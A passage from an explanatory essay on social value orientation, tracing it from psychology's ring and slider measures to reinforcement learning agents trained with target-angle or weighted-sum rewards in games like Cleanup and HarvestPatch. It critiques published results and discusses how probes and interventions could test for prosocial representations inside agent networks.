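# Social value orientation in reinforcement learning agents, and whether it shows inside their networks

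## Social value orientation, social dilemmas and trained agents: the background

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from social psychology of how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Psychologists express it as an angle. At 0° a person counts only their own payoff, at 45° they count their own and the other person's equally, at 90° they count only the other person's, and at a negative angle they value the other person's loss. More recently, researchers have built these angles into the rewards of reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. The agents play games in which helping the group lowers an agent's own payoff.

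In one of these games, pollution builds up in a river, and when the water gets too dirty, apples stop growing in the orchard nearby. Suppose two agents both clean the river. In training, the first earned reward when other players ate apples as well as when it ate them itself. The second earned reward only for its own apples, but it learned to clean because a clean river means more apples for it later. The two agents behave the same way, but do their networks differ? In particular, does the prosocial agent represent the outcomes of its co-players (the other agents in the game) in some way that the selfish one does not? Nobody seems to have examined the networks of SVO-trained populations to check. The evidence has to come from similar cases, and how much we can conclude from them depends on details of the measure, the games and the tools.

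### How people weigh each other's payoffs

Much of game theory assumes that players care only about their own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Social Propensities* (MacCoun and Polcz, 2017) gives a version in which each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting gives a player 4 more points whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 4 each when they could have had 8.

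Plenty of people cooperate anyway. Interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978, explains this with a distinction between two payoff tables. The "given" matrix holds the payoffs that the rules of the game lay down. Players convert it, according to what they care about, into an "effective" matrix, and they act on that. If both players care about the sum of their payoffs, the game changes as follows (own payoff first, given values before the arrow and effective values after it):

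| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self cooperates | 8, 8 → 16, 16 | 0, 12 → 12, 12 |
| Self defects | 12, 0 → 12, 12 | 4, 4 → 8, 8 |

In the effective game, cooperation is the better move whatever the other player does. Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Interest and Beyond*, note that the conversion to this game may involve careful thought, a quick rule of thumb or almost no processing at all. So even for people, the theory predicts behaviour without specifying the mental process that produces it.

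Van Lange and colleagues credit early work by David Messick, Charles McClintock and others with moving the theory beyond rational self-interest. Part of Messick and McClintock's 1968 contribution was a method for separating motives from expectations. A person who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be greedy, or may expect the other player to defect and want to avoid getting zero. Messick and McClintock used "decomposed" games, in which one person alone chooses between preset divisions of money or points. The other person makes no move, so the chooser doesn't have to guess what they will do.

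Griesinger and Livingston (1973) then gave these choices a geometry. Put the chooser's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis, and every possible division becomes a point on a plane. An orientation is a direction on that plane. Someone with angle θ values a division at cos θ times their own payoff plus sin θ times the other's, and prefers whichever point lies furthest in their direction. The types that psychologists had already named fall out as particular angles:

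- altruistic, 90°: maximise the other's payoff;
- prosocial, 45°: maximise the sum;
- individualistic, 0°: maximise one's own payoff;
- competitive, −45°: maximise one's lead over the other.

The circle also has regions with labels like "martyr" and "sadistic", where people would accept harm to themselves, but researchers rarely find anyone there, and they rarely find altruists either. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, point out that the usual experiments involve strangers and almost never include anything that might trigger altruism, such as another person's suffering. In their summary of earlier research, 50–60% of people are classified as prosocial, 20–30% as individualists and 5–10% as competitors.

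The geometry also gives the threshold at which a player is prosocial enough to prefer cooperating. In the dilemma above, a player who cooperates gives up 4 points and adds 8 to the other player's score, whichever move the other player makes. The player therefore prefers to cooperate when 8 sin θ exceeds 4 cos θ, which happens above about 27°. A different payoff table would change the threshold, so the same person can reliably cooperate in one game and reliably defect in another.

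A single angle leaves out fairness. Some people who look prosocial want the largest total, and others want equal shares. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, used extra questions to separate the two motives in 79 consistently prosocial people. About 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45% closer to wanting the largest total. MacCoun and Polcz dislike the word "prosocial" because it has too many meanings. They would rather name the rule a person follows, such as "MaxJoint" for maximising the sum.

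### Putting a number on it

The older instrument is the ring measure, which asks for 24 choices between neighbouring points on a circle. A brain-imaging study, *Social preferences correlate with cortical thickness of the orbito-frontal cortex* (2021), used a circle centred on €15 for each person. One question offered a choice between €28 for oneself and €22.50 for the other person, or €29.50 and €18.90. The second option gives the chooser €1.50 more and the other person €3.60 less. By the geometry above, only someone whose SVO angle is below roughly 22.5°, halfway between the two points on the circle, should take it. Adding the 24 chosen points as vectors gives a total whose direction is the person's SVO.

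In practice people are erratic on the ring. When Murphy and colleagues gave it to 56 people, only 55% answered consistently, and the angles from two sessions two weeks apart correlated at about 0.60. Their replacement, the slider measure, reached 0.92 over one week, and 98% of respondents gave answers that formed a coherent ranking. It has six main items. Each is a line between two of four ideal divisions: 50 for self and 100 for the other (altruistic), 85 and 85 (prosocial), 100 and 50 (individualistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive). The respondent marks a favourite point on each line, and the score is

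SVO = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)).

Subtracting 50 moves the origin to the centre of the circle on which the four ideal points lie. Here is how one invented respondent might answer, with the payoff to self first in each pair:

| Item | One end | Other end | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
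| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 64, 66 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 90, 60 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |

The six choices average 84.8 for self and 71.8 for the other. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 34.8 and 21.8. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.63, whose arctangent is 32.1°. Murphy and colleagues class people above 57.15° as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists, and those below −12.04° as competitors. This respondent is therefore prosocial, nearly 10° above the cutoff for individualists.

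The cut-offs look strange because the six items cover only part of the plane. A perfect altruist scores 61.39° on the slider instead of 90°, and a perfect competitor −16.26° instead of −45°. Each cut-off lies halfway between the scores of neighbouring ideal types. The arithmetic of the items also implies that a person who applied one fixed pair of weights to every item would always choose an end of the line, and so could produce only a few different scores. Anyone with weights between about 23° and 45° would score 37.09°, and anyone between 0° and about 22° would score 7.82°. The slider puts such people in the right order, but a score on it is not equivalent to the same angle on the ring.

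This may partly explain a pattern in the data from *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025). The study followed an American online panel for four years, starting with 1,009 people. The average score was 23.86°, but the scores had one peak near 10° and another near 35°, not far from the two values that strict consistency would produce.

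The choice of items matters for competitors as well. Liu and colleagues compared the slider with an older questionnaire, the triple dominance measure, in which every question offers a prosocial, an individualistic and a competitive option. Among 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions, the slider picked out fewer competitors, which accounted for about a third of the disagreement between the two instruments. Many slider items have no competitive option at all, and where competition sits on the same line as individualism, competitors tended to choose as individualists do. An orientation can only show in a situation that gives it an outlet, and that applies to agents in a game as much as to people with a questionnaire. (Language models can fill in the slider too, though Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*,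 found that their scores depend on the type of prompt and show signs of order bias.)

Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma. People with higher angles cooperated more, but the correlation was only 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variance. The correlation is probably weak partly because a single choice in the game is noisy and so hard to predict from any measure. Frei and colleagues found that people's slider scores kept much of their rank order over four years (a correlation of 0.58) and were more stable than their choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Still, one cooperative act is poor evidence of a person's orientation, and it seems right to be equally cautious about inferring an agent's orientation from its cleaning one river.

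### Games that take a thousand steps

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Players' interests only conflict in chess and only agree in a game like Hanabi, where everyone wins or loses together. Social value orientation matters most in mixed-motive games, because players can choose whether to give something up for someone else.

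A 2 × 2 table leaves out most of what makes real cooperation difficult, though, because players make only one decision and are given the cooperative option. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use games in which players move around a grid and have to discover how to cooperate. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) used two of these games, each with five players and episodes of 1,000 steps.

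In Cleanup, five players share an orchard and a river. Each apple a player collects is worth 1 point. Pollution builds up in the river at random but at a steady average rate. The dirtier the water, the slower the apples grow, and past a threshold they stop growing. A player can remove a little pollution at a time, but only from the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean. Cleaning earns no points. In the short term, each player scores more by staying in the orchard while someone else cleans, but if all five do that, there are soon no apples left. Economists call this kind of problem a public goods game.

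In Harvest, players have to avoid picking too many apples. Apples regrow only if unpicked apples remain nearby, and they regrow faster when there are more of them. In HarvestPatch, the variant that McKee and colleagues used, apples grow in separate patches. Once players have picked every apple in a patch, no more grow there for the rest of the episode. Taking the last apple in a patch therefore earns a player 1 point, but if everyone leaves it, the patch can keep producing apples for the group. Cooperation is harder to identify here than in Cleanup, because a player that leaves the last apple may be holding back or may just be going somewhere else.

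Both games also give players a beam that takes 50 points from whoever it hits and 1 point from whoever fires it. In both, a player sees only a 15 × 15 window of the grid, centred on itself, so an agent at the river may not see its co-players eating. If its network contains any estimate of how they are doing, that estimate has to come partly from memory or inference.

The apples and beam penalties are the given payoffs. To make an agent prosocial, the designer writes an SVO angle, the assigned orientation, into the training reward, either by penalising rewards that stray from a target angle or by adding a weighted share of the co-players' rewards to the agent's own. McKee and colleagues draw the parallel with interdependence theory. However, Kelley and Thibaut placed the conversion from given to effective payoffs in the player, whereas for these agents it happens in the training code, outside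 the network, and the network may not learn a copy of it.

### How an actor-critic agent learns

Most of these agents are actor-critic agents. The actor, or policy, chooses actions. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come, counting distant rewards less than near ones. In the network of McKee and colleagues, the image of the agent's surroundings passes through a layer that picks out local visual patterns, then through some further processing, and then into an LSTM, a memory unit that carries a running summary from one step to the next. The LSTM's output activations are the hidden state. One simple readout turns the hidden state into a probability for each action (nine of them in Cleanup), and another turns it into a single number, the critic's prediction.

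The agent learns from the difference between what the critic predicted and what happened. Suppose the agent is at the river and the critic predicts 10 points from here on. The agent cleans and gets no reward, but the water is now a little clearer, and the critic's new prediction is 10.5. With a discount of 1% per step, that is worth about 10.4 at the time of cleaning, which is 0.4 more than predicted. The algorithm therefore makes cleaning slightly more probable in similar situations and slightly raises the critic's earlier prediction. If the result had been worse than predicted, cleaning would have become less probable. In practice, each comparison usually covers several steps, and training takes an enormous number of steps.

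No step in this procedure refers to other players. The 10 and the 10.5 are forecasts of the agent's own apples, plus a share of the co-players' apples if the reward includes one. In both cases the update can be +0.4 and the agent cleans more, so two agents with different assigned orientations can learn the same behaviour.

After training, the policy runs without the critic but still uses the hidden state that both helped shape. In the agents of McKee and colleagues, an extra training task called contrastive predictive coding also shaped the hidden state. This task trains it to carry information that helps distinguish the real next observations from decoys. Co-players are part of what an agent observes, so its hidden state may contain a fair amount of information about them for reasons unrelated to the reward.

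### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity from the hidden state. In the river example, they might let an agent play many episodes and record its hidden state at every step, along with the number of apples its co-players collect over the next 50 steps. They would then fit a linear regression on some of the episodes to predict the number of apples from the hidden state, and test it on the rest. If it predicts well, the hidden state contains that information in a form that a simple readout can use.

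A probe cannot show whether the policy uses the information that the probe decodes. Even a selfish agent has reason to keep track of co-players, because they eat apples that it could have had. Running the same regression on an untrained network, or directly on the image, helps to some extent by showing how much of the information was available before the agent learned anything. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it might be present in a form that a linear readout misses.

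To test whether the activations affect the agent's behaviour, researchers can intervene by changing them while it plays. They can push the hidden state along the direction that the probe found, so that the probe predicts the co-players will do badly. They can also remove that direction, or replace the hidden state with one from another episode. If the agent then cleans more or less than before, something they changed affects its choices.

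This is stronger evidence, but it has two problems. A large push can put the network in a state that never came up in training, and the change in behaviour may then be a malfunction, so a careful study also tries pushes of the same size in random directions. The direction may also represent more than the quantity it is named for. In Cleanup, the co-players' future apples and the agent's own future apples both depend on the state of the river, so a probe trained on one will pick up some of the other. A push along that direction could then make the prosocial agent and the selfish agent change their cleaning by the same amount. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter would need a situation where the two quantities differ, such as a second orchard, fed by the same river, that the co-players can reach and the agent cannot.

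## Populations trained toward a target reward angle

McKee and colleagues brought social value orientation into mixed-motive reinforcement learning in 2020, mainly to test whether groups with a spread of preferences would do better than groups in which every agent had the same preferences, as in most earlier studies. To do this, they wrote a target angle into each agent's reward. Because of how they did so, the labels "selfish" for 0° and "altruistic" for 90° can mislead. An agent assigned 0° isn't indifferent to its co-players, and agents that are all assigned 90° can end up behaving in opposite ways.

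### A penalty for missing the target

The reward starts from a measurement of how the players are doing relative to each other. Divide the mean reward of an agent's co-players by the agent's own reward, and take the arctangent:

observed reward angle = arctan(co-players' mean reward / own reward)

If the agent has all the reward, the angle is 0°. If everyone has the same amount, it is 45°, and if the co-players have some reward and the agent has none, it is 90°. The agent then trains on its own reward minus a penalty for the gap between this angle and its assigned orientation:

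training reward = own reward − w × |assigned orientation − observed reward angle|

The weight w sets how much the gap matters. McKee and colleagues used 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup.

A player doesn't eat an apple on every step, so the rewards of a single step would often give a useless ratio, such as zero divided by zero. McKee and colleagues therefore used running totals that fade over time. They took this device from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, which is also where Cleanup comes from. On each step, a player's old total shrinks by a fixed fraction and any new reward is added:

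new total = γλ × old total + reward on this step

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a number the designer picks. Hughes and colleagues needed the totals for a different reward, which penalizes an agent for having either more or less than its co-players.

Suppose an agent's running total is 4 and its four co-players have totals of 8, 2, 2 and 0, which average 3. The observed reward angle is arctan(3/4), or about 37°. If the agent's assigned orientation is 75°, the gap is 38°. With angles in radians (the usual output of an arctangent function) and the HarvestPatch weight, the agent loses 0.13 points on this step. The penalty applies on every step, so an agent that stayed at this angle would have to eat an apple every seven or eight steps to offset it.

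Only the ratio of the rewards affects the penalty. If every player's total doubles, the observed angle stays the same, so the penalty does not favour a group with high rewards over one with low rewards. The angles therefore have slightly different meanings here than usual.

With a target of 45°, the penalty is zero when the agent's reward equals its co-players' average, as when both are 12. If the agent gets 10 and its co-players average 20, the group does much better, but the agent is penalized because the observed angle is 63°. An agent trained this way resembles the people in the slider study by Murphy and colleagues who wanted equal shares more than those who wanted the largest total.

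At 90°, the penalty disappears when the agent has nothing and someone else has something, whether the co-players have one apple or a hundred. The agent's own apples still count in its favour because they are the first term of the reward. Eating an apple therefore adds to a "90° altruist's" reward directly but also incurs a penalty.

Under the target-angle reward, a 0° agent loses points whenever its co-players' totals rise relative to its own. This makes it closer to a mild competitor than to an individualist, so tracking other players can help even this agent's critic predict its reward.

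Some evidence that this matters in practice comes from Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, who built the same reward into nine games and trained uniform groups at five angles. In a separate experiment, they trained agents on their own rewards alone. These are the returns for four of the games:

| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | Own reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.02 | 0.06 | 50.58 | 1060.25 | 1410.53 | 0 |
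| Harvest: Open | 79.71 | 68.96 | 68.28 | 238.40 | 254.54 | 67 |
| Coins | 11.81 | 60.38 | 160.43 | 162.25 | 162.46 | 39 |
| Mushrooms | 5.94 | 51.26 | 291.55 | 321.22 | 400.85 | 232 |

In Mushrooms, agents trained on their own rewards earned 232, and agents with a 0° target earned about 6. Some mushrooms in that game reward every player, and others reward everyone except the player who eats them, so a 0° agent has a reason to avoid both kinds. In Coins, where a player can take coins in a way that makes the other player lose points, 0° agents also did worse than those trained on their own rewards. There was no such drop in Harvest. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments may differ in other ways, but it is consistent with how the reward angle is calculated.

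The table also shows that cooperation jumps between 45° and 67.5° rather than rising smoothly with the angle. Groups at 45° earned little in Clean Up and nothing extra in Harvest, while groups at 67.5° did well in both. The exact position of the jump is probably unreliable, because Guo and colleagues chose the weight that worked best at 90° and kept it fixed for the other angles, and their settings for Clean Up list a single training run.

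In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) kept the angles but replaced the penalty from McKee's earlier work with a weighted sum of the agent's own reward and its co-players' mean reward.

### What the populations earned

In the 2020 experiments, each population had 30 agents, and five of them played in each episode. For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same assigned orientation (0°, 45° or 90°), and 80 mixed ones. The mixed populations had mean angles of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°, with varying spread around the mean.

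The usual measure of success in this field is collective return, the sum of what all the agents earn. Uniform altruists did fairly well on this measure in both games. In Cleanup, however, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° did best, earning 1938.5 on average, more than three times the 563.8 of the uniform 90° populations.

Collective return doesn't show who got the apples, so McKee and colleagues also calculated an equality score based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A score of 1 means that every agent earned the same, and 0 means that one agent earned everything.

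| Population | Mean angle | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 0.76 | 0.87 |

By the formula that Hughes and colleagues give for this kind of score, the score is k/N if k out of N agents share all the reward equally and the rest get nothing. The uniform altruists in HarvestPatch scored 0.29, the same as if 29% of the agents had split all the apples equally and the other 71% got none. The real distribution was surely less tidy, but it must have been very unequal.

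A high equality score doesn't necessarily mean that agents are doing well. Selfish populations in HarvestPatch scored 0.90, and agents that strip the patches bare can be equally badly off. McKee and colleagues therefore used the median return, which is the return of the middle-ranked agent. It is high only if the group produces a lot and most of its members get a share. In HarvestPatch, the median return averaged 27.8 across the mixed populations and 15.8 across the uniform ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2 (p = 0.020).

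The collective return of 1938.5 is much larger than these medians, probably because it covers all 30 agents in the population. That would be about 65 per agent, whereas a fairly even split among five players would give each nearly 390. An average median of 14.4 is then plausible, since it includes the mixed populations with lower angles, which earned less.

### Why identical altruists split up

The uniformly altruistic populations had low equality scores, which McKee and colleagues didn't expect. In these populations, most agents worked for the group and a few specialised in collecting the reward, even though all of them had the same assigned orientation and learning algorithm.

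Part of the explanation is arithmetic. An agent's observed angle is above 45° only if its co-players earn more than it does on average, which puts the agent below the group average. Not every agent can be below average, so if a group of agents with 90° targets earns any reward, at least one must miss its target by 45° or more.

This doesn't explain why a few agents miss by a long way, when all of them could miss by the same amount. McKee and colleagues describe the split as a way to break the symmetry between agents with identical preferences. The shape of the reward suggests how that could happen. Take a 90° agent in HarvestPatch whose co-players' running totals average 2, and suppose that the totals fade by 4% per step. The agent's average reward then depends on how much it eats:

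| Apples per 100 steps | Own running total | Observed angle | Penalty per step | Reward per step after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 45° | 0.157 | −0.077 |
| 16 | 4 | 27° | 0.221 | −0.061 |
| 32 | 8 | 14° | 0.265 | +0.055 |

Eating a moderate amount is worse than eating either nothing or a lot. The first few apples pull the angle sharply away from the 90° target. An agent that already eats a lot incurs most of the possible penalty, because the gap from the target can't grow past 90°, so each extra apple adds reward with little further penalty. Agents will therefore learn to eat less if they happen to eat little early in training, and more if they happen to eat a lot.

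The result depends on the weight and on the fade rate and co-players' totals, which are invented for this example. With Cleanup's weight of 0.1, the dip in the middle almost vanishes and eating a lot is clearly best. Cleanup's layout may help separate the roles, since an agent at the river can't eat. Equality among uniform altruists was a little higher in Cleanup than in HarvestPatch.

McKee and colleagues call this a "lazy agent" approach, a term they take from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, the problem arises when two agents share one team reward. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's experiments get in its way and lower the team's score, so the second agent learns to do nothing. In a two-player football team, for instance, the weaker scorer may learn never to shoot. The altruists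 resemble these lazy agents only loosely, because the altruists that go without apples may be doing all the cleaning.

Interdependence theory predicted something similar for people. Kelley and Thibaut observed that in many games, when one person acts to benefit a second, the second does better by following their own given payoffs than by being equally selfless. For example, if two people at a door each insist that the other go first, neither gets through.

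Agents also take on unequal roles under other rewards. Hughes and colleagues found that in groups of five agents that all disliked being ahead of the others, two did most of the cleaning. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compared several social rewards in three games, including SVO as a weighted sum, and found that the most productive set-ups often left one agent with almost nothing. The target-angle reward may make roles more unequal, but games in which someone has to do unrewarded work seem to encourage unequal roles anyway.

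The split complicates comparisons between prosocial and selfish agents, because the assigned orientation doesn't predict what an agent does here. A taker's behavior alone gives little reason to call it an altruist.

### Did the mixture help?

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity let the mixed populations avoid this problem. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers, because the populations also differed in their mean angle. The uniform populations had means of 0°, 45° and 90°, and no mixed population had a mean of 0° or 90°. The successful mixed populations in Cleanup had a mean of 75°, so there were no uniform populations with the same mean to compare them with.

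A target of 75° lets an agent earn a little over a quarter of its co-players' average reward, whereas a target of 90° lets it earn nothing. Perhaps a uniform 75° population would have shared its apples fairly well too. The uniform and mixed populations have only one mean target in common, 45°, and there the mixed populations were slightly less equal in HarvestPatch (0.95 against 0.97) and considerably less equal in Cleanup (0.38 against 0.54).

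The comparison of medians has the same weakness. It compares all 80 mixed populations with all 12 uniform ones, and the uniform group includes the two extreme angles. A low median is likely at those angles, because few agents look after the river or the patches at 0° and most agents go without reward at 90°.

Comparing only the mixed populations with one another is a better test of whether diversity helps. In HarvestPatch, populations with more spread in their reward angles had slightly higher median returns when the mean angle was high (p = 0.030). In Cleanup, the same analysis showed no clear effect (p = 0.30). The direct evidence that spread helps is therefore modest and limited to one of the two games.

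McKee and colleagues also treat the higher medians as a sign that agents from mixed populations learned more general policies, meaning ones that work with a wide range of partners. But the medians come from agents playing within their own populations. A test of generality would put agents in groups with partners they hadn't trained with.

A 2021 follow-up by McKee, Leibo and colleagues, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured diversity as roughly the chance that two agents from a population would choose different actions in the same situation. In HarvestPatch, populations of four agents with mixed SVO angles were more diverse than populations without SVO, but populations in which all four had the same angle were not (p = 0.99). This supports the claim that mixing the angles produces different behaviour. The study also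 placed agents in groups from other populations. HarvestPatch agents from larger, more diverse populations earned no more reward in these groups than agents that had trained only with copies of themselves. That diversity came from population size and not from SVO, so the result doesn't directly test the 2020 claim, but it shows that more varied training partners don't always lead to higher rewards in this game. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a 2023 paper on mixed populations, still describes the connection between diverse preferences and success with new partners as under-explored.

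### Angle and behaviour in two populations

To see how individual agents behaved, McKee and colleagues took one mixed population from each game and recorded 100 episodes of play, each with five randomly chosen agents. Both populations had earned high returns in training and had a mean angle of 75° with a standard deviation of 7.5°.

In each game, agents with higher assigned orientations behaved more prosocially. Because the regression slopes are per degree and hard to judge, the last column below converts them into the expected difference between an agent at 67.5° and one at 82.5° (one standard deviation below and above the mean).

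| Game | What they measured | Slope per degree | Difference over 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Observed reward angle | 1.51 | 23° |
| HarvestPatch | Leaving the last apple in a patch (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.0065 | 0.10 |
| HarvestPatch | Distance kept from other agents | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Cleanup | Observed reward angle | 2.08 | 31° |
| Cleanup | Pollution cleaned per episode | 1.68 | 25 |
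| Cleanup | Apples in view when leaving to clean | 0.028 | 0.42 |

An agent that never eats the last apple in a patch has an abstention score of 1. Eating a last apple early in the episode lowers the score more than eating one late, because the patch would have had longer to produce apples. Several agents in one patch can empty it quickly, so keeping apart helps a group to harvest without destroying its patches. In the population that McKee and colleagues examined, higher-angle agents tended to keep further away from others. The difference is real, but if the distance is in grid cells, it is less than a tenth of a cell.

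The last row of the table concerns what McKee and colleagues call behavioural preparedness. Agents that respond only to their own short-term rewards tend to go to clean once the apples have run out. Higher-angle agents were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. The effect was the same size after McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent went to clean, so it wasn't just a result of making more trips.

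These results are limited evidence of how selfish and prosocial agents differ. If the angles followed a normal distribution, the lowest of 30 agents would typically be at about 60°. No agent was near 0°, so the comparison is between strongly prosocial agents and even more prosocial ones. Each game had only one population, so the 100 episodes can't show whether another population with the same angles would have developed the same habits.

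The agents' observed angles were mostly lower than their targets, which McKee and colleagues interpret as the agents behaving somewhat more selfishly than their SVO would suggest. But some shortfall was unavoidable however the agents behaved. Even in a group where nearly every target is above 60°, at least one agent must earn the group's average reward or more, and that agent's observed angle can't exceed 45°. The steep slopes suggest that the agents with the lowest targets earned this much. An agent with a target of 65° might therefore look fairly selfish in this group but generous in a population with a mean of 15°.

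The high-angle agents may not have learned to respond to how their co-players are doing. An agent with a high target can reduce its penalty by increasing its co-players' reward or by lowering its own. Leaving the last apple, staying away from busy patches and walking off while apples are in view all lower its own reward, and a policy of avoiding apples would produce much of this behaviour without any estimate of how the co-players are doing. Cleaning is harder to explain that way, since an agent could avoid apples just as well by standing still. But an agent that cleans a lot may simply have learned that time at the river goes with a smaller penalty. One could test this by walling the co-players off from the orchard partway through an episode. If the agent stopped cleaning, it would have to be using some information about them, but if it carried on, it might be ignoring them or just following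 a habit.

McKee and colleagues trained 5,520 agents across the two games. They report only behaviour and returns, and didn't examine any agent's hidden state.

The uniform populations would be a good place to look for orientation inside the networks. A 90° taker and a 0° agent may both spend their time eating apples although they were trained toward different targets, while a 90° giver and a 90° taker behave differently despite sharing a target. Comparing hidden states within both pairs would help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of what an agent does and sees. The experimenter would have to be careful about the inputs. Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe every player's running total on each step, and with that input a probe could probably read the co-players' rewards from the hidden state of almost any agent, whatever its orientation.

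## Agents trained on a weighted sum of own and others' rewards

The other common way to write an orientation into a reward has no target and no penalty. An agent with assigned orientation θ trains on

training reward = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × co-players' mean reward

This method applies the psychologists' geometry directly, with an agent in place of the person who divides the money. A year after McKee, Bai and Fiske adopted it, Udari Madhushani and colleagues used it to train agents at angles from −15° to 90° in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Some of their prosocial agents seem to have learned to cooperate while ignoring their partners.

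### The same angle, two different preferences

Both rewards use angles, but they give an agent at 45° different incentives. The table below leaves out the smoothing of rewards over time. It calculates the target-angle reward with angles in radians and the weight of 0.2 that McKee and colleagues used in HarvestPatch.

| Own reward | Co-players' mean reward | Weighted sum at 45° | Target-angle reward at 45° |
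|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.07 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 100 | 70.71 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.07 | 9.84 |

In the second row, the weighted sum is 0.707 × 0 + 0.707 × 10 = 7.07. For the target-angle reward, the observed angle is 90°, which misses the target by 45°, or 0.785 radians, and 0.2 times that gives a penalty of 0.16. An agent trained on the weighted sum would give up its own point so that its co-players could have ten each. An agent trained toward the target angle would refuse, even if they could have a hundred each, because the target-angle reward depends on the co-players' rewards only through their ratio to the agent's own.

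The two rewards also differ at 0°. Under the weighted sum, the agent's reward does not depend on its co-players' rewards, whereas an agent with a 0° target loses reward when its co-players do well. The weighted-sum agent is therefore a better selfish control for comparing networks.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the critic also predicts a weighted sum, which is cos θ times the agent's own future reward plus sin θ times its co-players'. The critic could learn the two predictions separately and add them, but it doesn't have to, because the training loss depends only on the total. The target-angle reward doesn't split into two terms this way.

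The weight an angle gives each co-player depends on the size of the group, because the formula uses the mean of the co-players' rewards. In a group of five, an apple for one co-player raises that mean by a quarter of a point, so an agent at 60° values its own apple at 0.50 and a co-player's at 0.22. To value every player's apple equally, the agent would need an angle of about 76° (whose tangent is 4), compared with 45° in a group of two.

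Guo and colleagues ran both kinds of reward in the same games. Their version of the weighted sum, which they call reward exchange, lets each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among its co-players. Apart from the units, this is a weighted sum with tan θ = (1 − s)/s. In the two-player game Coins, a coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2. These are the returns at each angle they tried up to 45°:

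| Reward | 0° | 14° | 22.5° | 26.6° | 36.9° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 39 | 93 | | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Target angle | 12 | | 60 | | | 160 |

Under the weighted sum, taking a coin of the other player's colour is worth cos θ − 2 sin θ, which falls to zero at 26.6°, the angle where the returns level off. At 14° such a coin is still worth taking, but only half as much as one of the agent's own colour, so the agent has a reason to go for its own first. With a target angle, the two players' points have no fixed weights relative to each other, so no such threshold can be calculated from the rules alone.

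A higher angle isn't always better for the group. In Clean Up, agents that valued a co-player's apple half as much as their own earned 1780, and agents that valued all apples equally earned 970. These weights correspond to angles of about 72° and 81° if there are seven players, as in Guo and colleagues' example code. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily which of its actions led to reward if it gives its own apples some extra weight.

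### Four agents in three small games

Madhushani and colleagues tested whether a spread of angles produces varied behaviour in games other than the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model for this research. They used three two-player games from Melting Pot, a DeepMind suite for testing agents in groups. In each game, the players walk around a room and pick up green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, the game calculates their payoffs from the resources they carry. A player with three green resources and one red counts as cooperating with 75% probability. Both players then lose their resources and start again with one of each colour.

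The games differ only in the payoffs:

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

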